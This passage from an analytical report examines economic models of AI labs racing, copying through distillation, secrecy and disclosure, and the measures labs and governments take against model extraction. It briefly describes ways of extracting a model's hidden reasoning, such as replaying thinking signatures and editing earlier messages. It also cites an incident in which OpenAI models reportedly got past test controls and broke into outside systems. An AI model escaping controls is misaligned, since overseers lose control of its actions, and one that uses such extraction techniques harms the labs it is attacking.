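Similarity can also make labs wait too long when their tests are unreliable. Suppose two labs' models are always both safe or both unsafe, an unsafe one costs 7, tests catch about 71% of flaws, and the first lab to release keeps 55% of the market. A lab that releases alone can expect to lose 0.16, while its rival watches what happens and can expect to earn 0.36. If neither releases, each can expect to earn 0.05. Neither lab wants to go first, although an early release by one of them would raise their combined profit from 0.1 to 0.2.

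That delay is too long only from the labs' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society would be large, the public is generally better off if neither lab releases in the first period, so the labs' reluctance to go first can protect the public.

Making labs pay for more of the harm could also slow releases, but full liability can make a lab too cautious. For a single lab, Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the harm to society and *C* is what consumers gain from a safe model per unit of the lab's profit. If *D* is 30 and *C* is 2, the lab should pay 10. If it paid the full 30 while keeping only a third of the benefits, it would hold back models worth releasing.

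No one could collect damages after an existential catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability could still deter unsafe releases, because the same failures can also cause smaller disasters, and a lab can't know in advance which kind of disaster a failure will cause.

### Which assumptions fit frontier labs

Most of the disagreement between the economic models comes from their assumptions about who is harmed when a lab's AI fails. If one lab's failure would destroy every lab, a lab's own caution gives it little protection, and racing becomes attractive. If each lab is harmed only by its own failures, it can even learn from a rival's. Real labs face both kinds of danger. A lab loses customers when its AI model gives bad advice, while a model that escapes human control could harm everyone. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable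 and a catastrophe more likely at the same time.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives much the same account of current incentives. It predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment against many types of accident, partly because safety and product quality are hard to separate. But it concludes that frontier labs neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are consistent with the racing models, but they don't show that the same firms would test more carefully if they had fewer rivals.

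The models also differ in their assumptions about where a new lab's resources come from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms, while Gan assumes that each lab brings its own computing power. The fixed pool better describes a period when chips are scarce, or a merger, since the combined company would keep both sets of chips. Gan's assumption better describes a newcomer with new money and new data centres. Neither fits well over several years, because the total supply keeps growing quickly.

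Tsoy's result depends on customers being able to judge safety. The travel agencies know how much a safer model reduces their costs, so the provider can charge for the improvement. If they couldn't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, the provider would have little commercial reason to spend more on safety. Better testing and disclosure could help with ordinary accidents, where the buyer bears the cost. They would help less with catastrophic risk, because even a well-informed agency would pay very little to reduce a danger that the whole world shares and that its own purchase hardly affects.

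## Economic models of copying, secrecy and disclosure

The racing models treat the value of being first as given, but copying reduces it. Labs can protect that value with secrecy, which also makes it harder for each lab to tell whether the others are holding back.

### The appropriability problem

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that competing firms will invest too little in invention. An invention is largely information, which costs a lot to produce but little to reproduce. It is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they hear it, and by then they have it without paying.

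AI labs partly avoid this difficulty by selling answers instead of methods. Customers can judge a model by its answers without learning how the lab built it. Distillation weakens this protection, because a rival can train its own model on the answers.

Patents are the usual legal remedy against copying, but most firms rely more on other methods. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed nearly 1,500 research laboratories in US manufacturing in 1994. On average, managers rated secrecy and lead time as effective for about half of their new products, and patents for about a third. This ranking may not carry over to AI, but there are reasons to expect it to. A patent requires the inventor to publish the method, and it would be hard to detect a rival using a patented training method in its own data centre.

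### How leakage affects safety investment

Capability leakage reduces the reward for being first, so labs have less reason to hurry. In Gan's racing model, cutting the commercial prize to a third lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, the same effect as halving the advantage of a head start. But commercial revenue also pays for safety staff and testing, so a lab with a smaller prize may be less able to afford safety work, even if it is more willing to wait.

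*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a frontier model's market share falls by 2.56 log points in its first year, to about 8% of its starting level, and that newer rival models account for four fifths of the loss. It concludes that labs invest too little in improving capability, because a planner would value a small improvement 17% more than the lab does. This underinvestment is Arrow's problem applied to AI. Adding a shared risk of catastrophe, as Gan does, could reverse the paper's conclusion.

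Leakage also shortens a lab's lead, so the lab has less time to test a model before a rival overtakes it. This pushes safety investment down. Leakage also brings more developers close to the frontier, which makes labs hurry more in most, but not all, economic models of racing.

The net effect could therefore go either way. Much depends on whether followers catch up by copying or by their own research.

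### A worked example

Suppose a lab earns $500 million a month from a new model, after the cost of serving customers, until a follower catches up, and nothing after that. If catching up takes six months, the model earns $3 billion, which is the most the lab can afford to spend on developing it. If catching up takes two months, the limit is $1 billion. A lab whose models cost $2 billion each to develop would then have to spend less, find investors willing to cover the losses, or stop developing frontier models.

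Now suppose the lab holds back a finished model for six weeks, or about a month and a half, to test its safety.

| | Six-month lag | Two-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Delay, follower copies released outputs | $3 billion, six weeks later | $1 billion, six weeks later |
| Delay, follower works independently | $2.25 billion | $0.25 billion |

A follower that copies released outputs can't begin until the release, so delaying the release postpones the leader's earnings but doesn't shorten its lead. If money loses 1% of its value each month, the delay costs the leader about $15 million on earnings of $1 billion.

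An independent rival keeps working while the leader tests, so the delay costs the leader $750 million whatever the lag. That is a quarter of the leader's earnings with a six-month lag and three quarters with a two-month lag. With a two-month lag, a model that cost $800 million to develop would make a profit without the delay but lose $550 million with it.

Many followers do both. Suppose a follower would catch up through its own research *I* months after the leader's model was ready, or by copying *c* months after its release. If the leader delays the release by *d* months, its lead lasts for

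the smaller of *c* and *I* − *d*.

With *I* = 6 and *c* = 2, the lead lasts two months with or without the six-week delay, and only a delay of more than four months would shorten it. If copying cut the lag from six months to two, the lab has lost two thirds of its earnings, but a six-week delay now costs it very little. If the follower's own research cut the lag, the same delay uses up most of the remaining lead. Because the measured lag is two months in both cases, we can't tell from it alone how much a safety delay would cost.

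The delay also postpones the copy by six weeks. This gives outsiders, such as software companies repairing flaws that the model could exploit, more time to prepare before either version is available.

This helps a leader less if it also has independent rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, are close competitors with their own research programmes, so either could lose customers to the other by waiting. The example also exaggerates how much a leader loses when another lab catches up, since contracts and habit keep some customers from leaving at once.

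### Selling outputs that rivals can copy

The example assumes that a lead earns the same amount every month, whatever its size. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) instead models customers who choose between a paid API and a free open model, so demand for the API rises with its lead in quality. In a simple case of the model, a customer's output is the square root of the product of the model's quality and the computing power used, and each unit of computing power costs 1. The customer's maximum profit before any fee is then a quarter of the model's quality.

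If the paid model has a quality of 12 and the free one 6, the customer will pay at most 1.5. If the free model improves to 10, the customer will pay at most 0.5. If quality rises by one point a month, the free model's lag has fallen from six months to two, so cutting the lag to a third also cuts the highest possible fee to a third.

A developer can also choose how much to reveal. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider an established developer, a business customer that adapts the developer's model, and a rival that enters later. Openness makes the model cheaper for the customer to adapt, but it also helps the rival. The customer's experience protects the established developer, because continuing to adapt a familiar model costs a company less than starting on another.

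Let *η* be the degree of openness, from 0 to 1, and *m* the strength of the experience effect. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the formulas of Xu and colleagues imply that the customer stays when

*m*(1 + *η*) ≥ *η*.

The developer can be fully open and still keep the customer if *m* is at least 0.5, but must limit openness to about 0.43 if *m* is 0.3. If *m* is 0.05, the limit is about 0.05, and closing the model that far would cost more than the customer is worth. Xu and colleagues find that such a developer instead opens its model fully, charges a high fee and gives up the later market. Secrecy is therefore most attractive to developers whose customers are moderately loyal. Forcing a strong developer to be open can backfire, because the developer may switch to charging high fees, which leads customers to invest less in adapting the model.

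Publishing models seems to be a long-term investment for developers. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates what model owners gain and lose from openness, using data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so the owners must expect most of the return later.

In these models, rivals learn from a developer's openness or compete with a free product, but they don't buy its outputs to train on. Allouah and colleagues do model training on outputs, but their model includes no payments. No economic model seems to combine paid API access with distillation yet.

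The worked example suggests why such a model would be useful. A rival might pay a lab only $480,000 for the 32 billion tokens of a large copying campaign. If a lead is worth $500 million a month, the lab loses money on the sale if those tokens shorten its lead by more than about 40 minutes. The lab can't charge the rival more because it can't tell the rival from any other customer, and a price high enough to deter copying would drive away everyone else.

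### Publishing every finding

Gan considers full disclosure, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. The labs then share a single frontier, and three racing labs slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. At that pace, the risk of catastrophe is 6%.

If all three labs publish their research immediately, none can get ahead. Extra research by one lab lets all of them finish sooner, so each still has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize.

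A shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. Suppose a lab does enough extra research to finish one month earlier on its own. With separate frontiers, it gains a full month's discounting, worth 0.25%, but bears only a third of the added danger. With a shared frontier, the same research brings everyone's finish forward by a third of a month, so the lab gains 0.083% and still bears a third of the danger that a full month would have added. Its gain and its share of the danger are now both a third of the full amounts, so it weighs them as the whole industry would. Its hurdle for another month of delay falls from 8.3% to the common rule's 0.25%.

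Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of this ideal:

- If labs publish late, each keeps a head start until it does. In Gan's calibration, a two-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.16, and a six-month one by 1.57.
- If labs keep some research private, they have a reason to speed up that part.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too. A foreign lab that published nothing could combine everyone else's work with its own and pull ahead.

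Distillation through an API resembles late and partial publication, because a rival gets some of the capability after release but none of the underlying methods. Distillation therefore weakens the contest without ending it, and it doesn't make the leader bear more of the danger its own research creates.

Arrow and Gan both describe inventors doing less research when information is free and they can't keep the benefit. Arrow treats this as a loss to society, while Gan treats it as a reduction in danger. But Gan holds safety research fixed and leaves out the problem of paying for it. A lab that can't profit from a new capability may also have trouble funding the work that makes it safe.

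### Detecting that a rival has stopped

Labs can also disclose their progress, or whether they have stopped, without revealing their methods. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has got and lasts until both have stopped, and a disaster ends all profits.

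In one example, if the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25% a year. Racing leads to disaster after one year on average. A firm that knows its rival has stopped will stop too, because the danger outweighs the extra profit. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, either can safely stop first.

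Slow detection makes stopping first expensive. Until the rival notices, it keeps advancing, which erodes the first firm's profits and prolongs the danger to both. Racing until disaster can then sustain itself, because neither firm gains by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the critical detection rate at

*rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*),

where *r* is the discount rate, *α* and *β* are the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profits, and *λ* is the yearly hazard. With *r* at 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.5/0.75 = 1/15 a year, or an average detection time of 15 years. Even very poor monitoring would therefore be enough in this example, provided that each firm is sure the other would stop in response.

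The problem is much harder when each firm doubts that the other would ever stop. If each puts the chance at only about 8%, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following expected payoffs, in years of current profit. The last two columns assume that a rival willing to stop does so on the agreed date.

| Average time to detect a stop | Race forever | Stop first | Stop on an agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped |
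|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| 1 month | 1.18 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |

When detection takes 30 months, two willing firms can keep an agreement to stop on a set date, because stopping on time is slightly better than waiting for proof. They can also end up racing, since neither wants to stop first.

Shortening the detection time to 12 months makes stopping harder, because proof then comes soon enough to be worth waiting for. Both firms wait, and the agreement collapses. Since stopping first is still worse than racing, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

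When detection takes one month on average, the rival would respond so quickly that stopping first is better than racing forever. Two firms that are both willing to stop then have at most a 38% probability of racing forever. In this example, the dangerous range runs from an average detection time of about 28 months down to about seven. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is low, while large ones would help.

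These results depend on two firms making irreversible decisions, and on the danger ending once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing systems stayed dangerous, only a growing risk would give firms a reason to stop. A high but constant risk would give them less to lose by continuing.

### Hidden capabilities

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, firms that pace themselves stay level with safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. Each firm keeps to this pace because its rival would otherwise start racing.

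Secrecy weakens that threat. If a model stays hidden for *L* months before deployment, a firm can race for *L* months before its rival notices. If safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, the firm gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* months of full-speed progress, which it keeps even if the rival then races too.

The length of the hidden period that firms can tolerate depends on the danger. Suppose full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits at 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, safety research advances at half that speed, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. The hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

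| Hazard per year | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 20% or more | Any length |

A hidden period of three and a half months, about as long as Anthropic kept Mythos-level ability from the public, would be compatible with pacing at the higher hazards in the table, but not at a hazard just above 10%. In these illustrative figures, secrecy matters most when the hazard is moderate. If it is low, firms race even without secrets, and if it is high enough, a firm has reason to keep pace with safety whatever its rival does.

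Keeping a model in-house prevents rivals from distilling it, but it also lengthens the time its capabilities stay hidden from them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an embedded outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could report on a lab's internal progress before deployment. Rivals would learn how capable the model was without getting outputs to train on.

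### When information about rivals raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams compete on skill minus safety, found that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous.

Suppose both of two teams know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then have a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, where *e* is how much it minds losing. It stays back only if

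*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2 and leaves an 80% risk of disaster. Copying could therefore do harm in this model by shortening the lead, which directly reduces the level of safety the leader can maintain.

If skills range from 0 to 5, the risk is zero when nobody knows anyone's skill, because both teams take full precautions. It is 3% if each team knows only its own skill, and about 10% if both skills are public. Public information lets a leader that is far ahead be more careful, but teams with no information already take full precautions, so it can't make them safer. It adds risk because teams take fewer precautions when they learn they are close. More information doesn't always raise the risk, though. If skills range only from 0 to 1, the risk is zero with no information, 56% when teams know only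 their own skill, and 42% when they know both.

Fudenberg and Koh's models can have the opposite result because firms in them act more than once. As *Racing to Ruin* points out, Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety levels in a single step, so no team can respond to what a rival does. They can use information only to judge how close the contest is. When firms can respond, they can also use information to reward a rival's restraint and respond to a breach, which can make restraint worthwhile.

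The same disclosure could increase or reduce danger among real labs. If an evaluator reported that two labs' unreleased models were equally capable, each lab might shorten its testing to get ahead. If the labs had already agreed to limit how fast they develop models, the report would show each that the other was keeping to the agreement. Disclosure is therefore more likely to reduce danger when labs have made commitments that rivals can check, and when they can react quickly to a breach.

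## What labs and governments have done to prevent copying

Since 2023, frontier labs have published less about their models, hidden more of the models' reasoning and checked their customers' identities more carefully. The US government has backed them with warnings and proposed sanctions, and in November 2026 it restricted the computing power that Chinese developers can rent abroad. Most of the labs' measures protect both public safety and company sales, so it is hard to tell which motive mattered more.

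### Publishing less

In March 2023, OpenAI left the size, design, training data and computing power of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. In September 2024, it hid the full reasoning traces of its o1 model, citing user experience, "competitive advantage" and safety monitoring. OpenAI wanted to read the traces for signs of bad behaviour, which works best if the model hasn't been trained to make them presentable, and it preferred not to show customers such raw text. That is a reason to hide the traces from customers, but not from outside safety researchers.

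In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A fixed delay makes more sense for protecting a lead of a few months than for limiting a safety risk, which would not normally disappear after six months.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index rather than greater secrecy, because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power. Fear of copying is only one explanation, since revealing training data also exposes a lab to copyright claims.

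### Hiding reasoning and checking customers

Claude now shows customers only a summary of its reasoning, but it needs the full earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic's API therefore sends the customer's program a thinking signature, which is a reference to the full reasoning. The program returns the signature with its next request, and Anthropic's servers use it to look up the reasoning. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

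With Claude Fable 5.1, released that month, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers commonly edit these to make Claude reveal the reasoning. The rule also restricts honest developers, who may edit this material for other reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. Existing accounts are exempt, which spares current customers but could let rivals avoid the rule by using stolen older accounts.

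Closing accounts one at a time doesn't stop a large campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so it can act against all of them together. It can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide proof.

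In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations using some of its advanced models, giving unsafe use as the reason. But some customers also had to pass the check to see summaries of a model's reasoning, which are more useful to someone trying to copy the model than to most criminals.

Resellers weaken both identity checks and regional bans, because a lab that verifies a reseller still doesn't know who sends the requests. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. But according to Anthropic's September report, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

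Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared finding illicit requests among legitimate ones to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought information sharing among the labs could help (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities.

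Closer cooperation raises a legal problem, because competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer can break antitrust law. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to help AI companies work together against espionage, theft and distillation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a similar effort in September. An exemption limited to sharing signs of fraud would do little harm to competition, but a broader one could let the leading labs coordinate on whom they serve or what they charge.

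### Protecting the weights

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, these limits slow a theft and give the lab time to notice. At 10 megabytes a second, for instance, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy one terabyte.

Anthropic said it adopted these controls because criminals or terrorists might use a stolen model to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The controls also protect its commercial lead, and a lab with either motive would do much the same thing.

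In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president told senior officials, including the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, to work with companies on protocols against the theft and copying of advanced models, according to Government Executive (2026). The memorandum also covered data centre security.

### Keeping the best models off the market

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for securing their own software. It said the model was too good at hacking for a general release. Epoch AI's review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, supported this claim. It found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear.

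Restricting access to Mythos Preview also kept its outputs away from rivals, but a later release gives some evidence that Anthropic was more worried about misuse than copying. On 9 June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards against misuse. Fable 5 had the coding and reasoning skills that rivals most want, which a lab worried mainly about copying would have kept back.

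Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. So Anthropic is mainly restricting access to dangerous skills, which fits the reason it gave.

Anthropic's motives in the first two months are less clear. It strengthened its filters against distillation for the launch of Fable 5, so it may have been waiting for those as well. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. It raised customers' usage limits when it announced a computing deal with SpaceX, which suggests that it had been short of capacity.

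Withholding a model can be expensive when recent models bring in most of a lab's revenue. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for more than three months before the public got Fable 5, but the cost is hard to find in the company's results because revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026. Its older models were selling well, and nobody knows how much more it would have earned with Mythos on sale. A lab whose public models were already behind would probably lose more by waiting. It would also lose feedback from the many users who find a model's faults.

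Governments can also keep a model off the market, as the US Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

### Official action against distillation

In Michael Kratsios's April memorandum to federal agencies, the White House office also promised to encourage US developers to share information with each other, help them detect extraction and work with them on ways to hold offenders to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the document as NSTM-4.

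The memorandum contained little about penalties. IAPS, a US think tank, asked in *AI Distillation Attacks* for specific ways to hold copiers accountable and for policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would leave Chinese labs "shaking in their boots". The State Department also told diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

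Congress has considered stronger measures. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

On 5 August, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim and two colleagues introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Within 180 days of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to determine which foreign companies had extracted capabilities from closed US models or had sold the fraudulent accounts used to do so. Within 210 days, it would have to put those companies on the Entity List, which restricts what US companies can sell them. The president would also have to freeze their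 property in the United States, but could waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

The bill defines an attack much more broadly than its title suggests. The definition would cover a small French company with no connection to China that opened an ordinary account in its own name, bought 5,000 answers and trained a model on them against the lab's terms. Breaching terms that specifically prohibit such training is enough, and there is no minimum volume. If the Commerce Department identified the company, the penalties would be mandatory unless the president waived them. A US company that did the same would face no penalty under the bill.

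The Center for Data Innovation (2026) had criticised the House bill for a similar weakness. Terms of service are private contracts that change often and forbid some harmless conduct, so a lab could in effect widen federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The center proposed limiting the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described, but not the French company.

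The US government already has the power to punish Chinese developers but has hesitated to use it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding the firms to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (Trivium China, 2026) reports that on 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The September advisory from the NSA and two other agencies named companies but did not penalise them.

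The BLADE Act would make it harder to keep waiting, because the president would have to justify each exemption to Congress. But the Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee in August, and supporters of the House bill were still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. A more modest bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson.

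Diplomacy has also produced little so far. Chinese officials made no firm commitments at the July meeting in Chengdu, and the two governments planned further AI talks for September. Quartz (2026) reports that China was discussing limits on foreign access to its most capable models, while the US government was considering whether to restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If both governments went ahead, each country's models would be harder to copy in the other country, and also harder to use there legitimately.

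### Signs that the defences work

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the first specific report of American defences slowing a follower's model, but it rests on one anonymous source, and a late company has an incentive to blame something outside its control. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai released instead, so ordinary engineering problems could explain much of the delay.

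A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

The new rule also makes it harder to measure how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. They may lose access to chips and to Claude's outputs at about the same time, so if they fall further behind, either loss could be the cause.

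### Who benefits from protection

The economic case for preventing copying is that a lab can't keep paying for research and safety work if rivals take the results. Anthropic adds that copying spreads dangerous skills without the safeguards. In its research, distillation from a frontier model helped produce dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, filtering out dangerous questions isn't enough, because a rival could build the same skills on general reasoning copied from answers to harmless questions. Anthropic benefits commercially from this conclusion, so outside tests would be valuable.

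*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that stopping distillation would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got past controls during testing and broke into systems at Hugging Face. But before a release, labs are under pressure to hurry mainly because rivals, including American ones, are doing their own research, and stopping distillation would not remove that pressure. Protection from copying does more to preserve a lab's income after release, which the lab can spend on safety or on going faster.

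The senators behind the BLADE Act make a different argument, based on theft, national security and American leadership, in Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). Kim wants to keep "as large a lead as possible". Neither their published remarks nor the bill's statement of purpose mentions safeguards. The bill would not require the labs it protects to do safety work or give outsiders access to their models, and consulting the Commerce Department would be voluntary.

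Critics can argue that laws against copying mainly shelter incumbents. Elon Musk says US labs distil each other's models too, but the Senate bill would punish only foreigners for it. Blocking cheap copies would also leave customers with fewer alternatives and give the leading labs more power over prices. But foreign developers could still do their own research and use open-weight models, so the laws would protect the leading labs more from copying than from competition in general.

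Secrecy does more certain harm to outside research. A researcher who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning can't check the full trace for signs of deception. Filters against misuse and copying prevented several organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5. In February Anthropic tightened verification for universities, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers had most often used these routes to set up false accounts. Some of the people best placed to find a model's flaws use the same routes. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping access easy, and independent researchers are among those harmed when access gets harder.

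### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Labs can let a few trusted outsiders see what they hide from everyone else. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

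OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access can look for problems that customers cannot see, including problems in unreleased models. If a lab keeps its best model in-house to prevent copying, these evaluators may be the only outsiders who examine it. A few evaluators can also keep secrets more safely than thousands of account holders can.

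Outside evaluators replace only part of the scrutiny lost when labs don't publish their weights and methods. The labs choose the evaluators, whereas anyone can study an open-weight model or a published method. Other researchers can't repeat an evaluator's tests without the same access, so they have to take the results largely on trust. METR works inside Anthropic by agreement with the company, unlike a bank examiner, who answers to a regulator with legal powers.

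The labs' control over confidential information matters most for unreleased models. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know how capable those models are, but a lab may consider that a commercial secret. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to compare the two labs more directly than either can, but it can tell each lab about the other only what their agreements allow.

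## What labs have done about safety under competitive pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made parts of their safety policies depend on what rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause that had applied regardless of what other labs did. Yet both companies stopped some training later that year, with competitors only months behind. Competition clearly affects what labs promise, but they publish so little about their safety work that it is much harder to tell whether competition has reduced it.

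### A race between volunteers

Company records can't show what a lab would have done if the race had been less close. Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers control the conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development.

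A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned the player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

A player who won or tied could then lose everything earned in the game. The probability of this loss was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe development. With a maximum of 60% and six unsafe choices in nine rounds, the risk was 40%. The researchers varied only the maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

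The researchers found no effect in the comparison they had planned in advance. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. They chose it more often when the maximum was 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that condition after seeing the first results.

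The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. If both players had last chosen safe development, a rival's switch to unsafe development multiplied a player's odds of following by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to 65%. Each step the player was behind the rival multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

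The effect of falling behind is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. It also reverses for players who had just chosen unsafe development, who were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect of imitation fell to a factor of about 1.3 and narrowly missed significance.

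The rules may also explain why players who were behind behaved as they did. Only winners and tied players could suffer the loss, so a player with little chance of winning could take the extra points at little risk. But a real lab that trails its rivals can still cause a catastrophe, and everyone would share the harm.

Every pair also raced under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the patterns as causal. Their players were individuals in a short game, without the boards, regulators and reputations that companies have. The experiment makes it plausible that one lab's carelessness spreads to others, but doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much.

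### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards those capabilities require. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, the company announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

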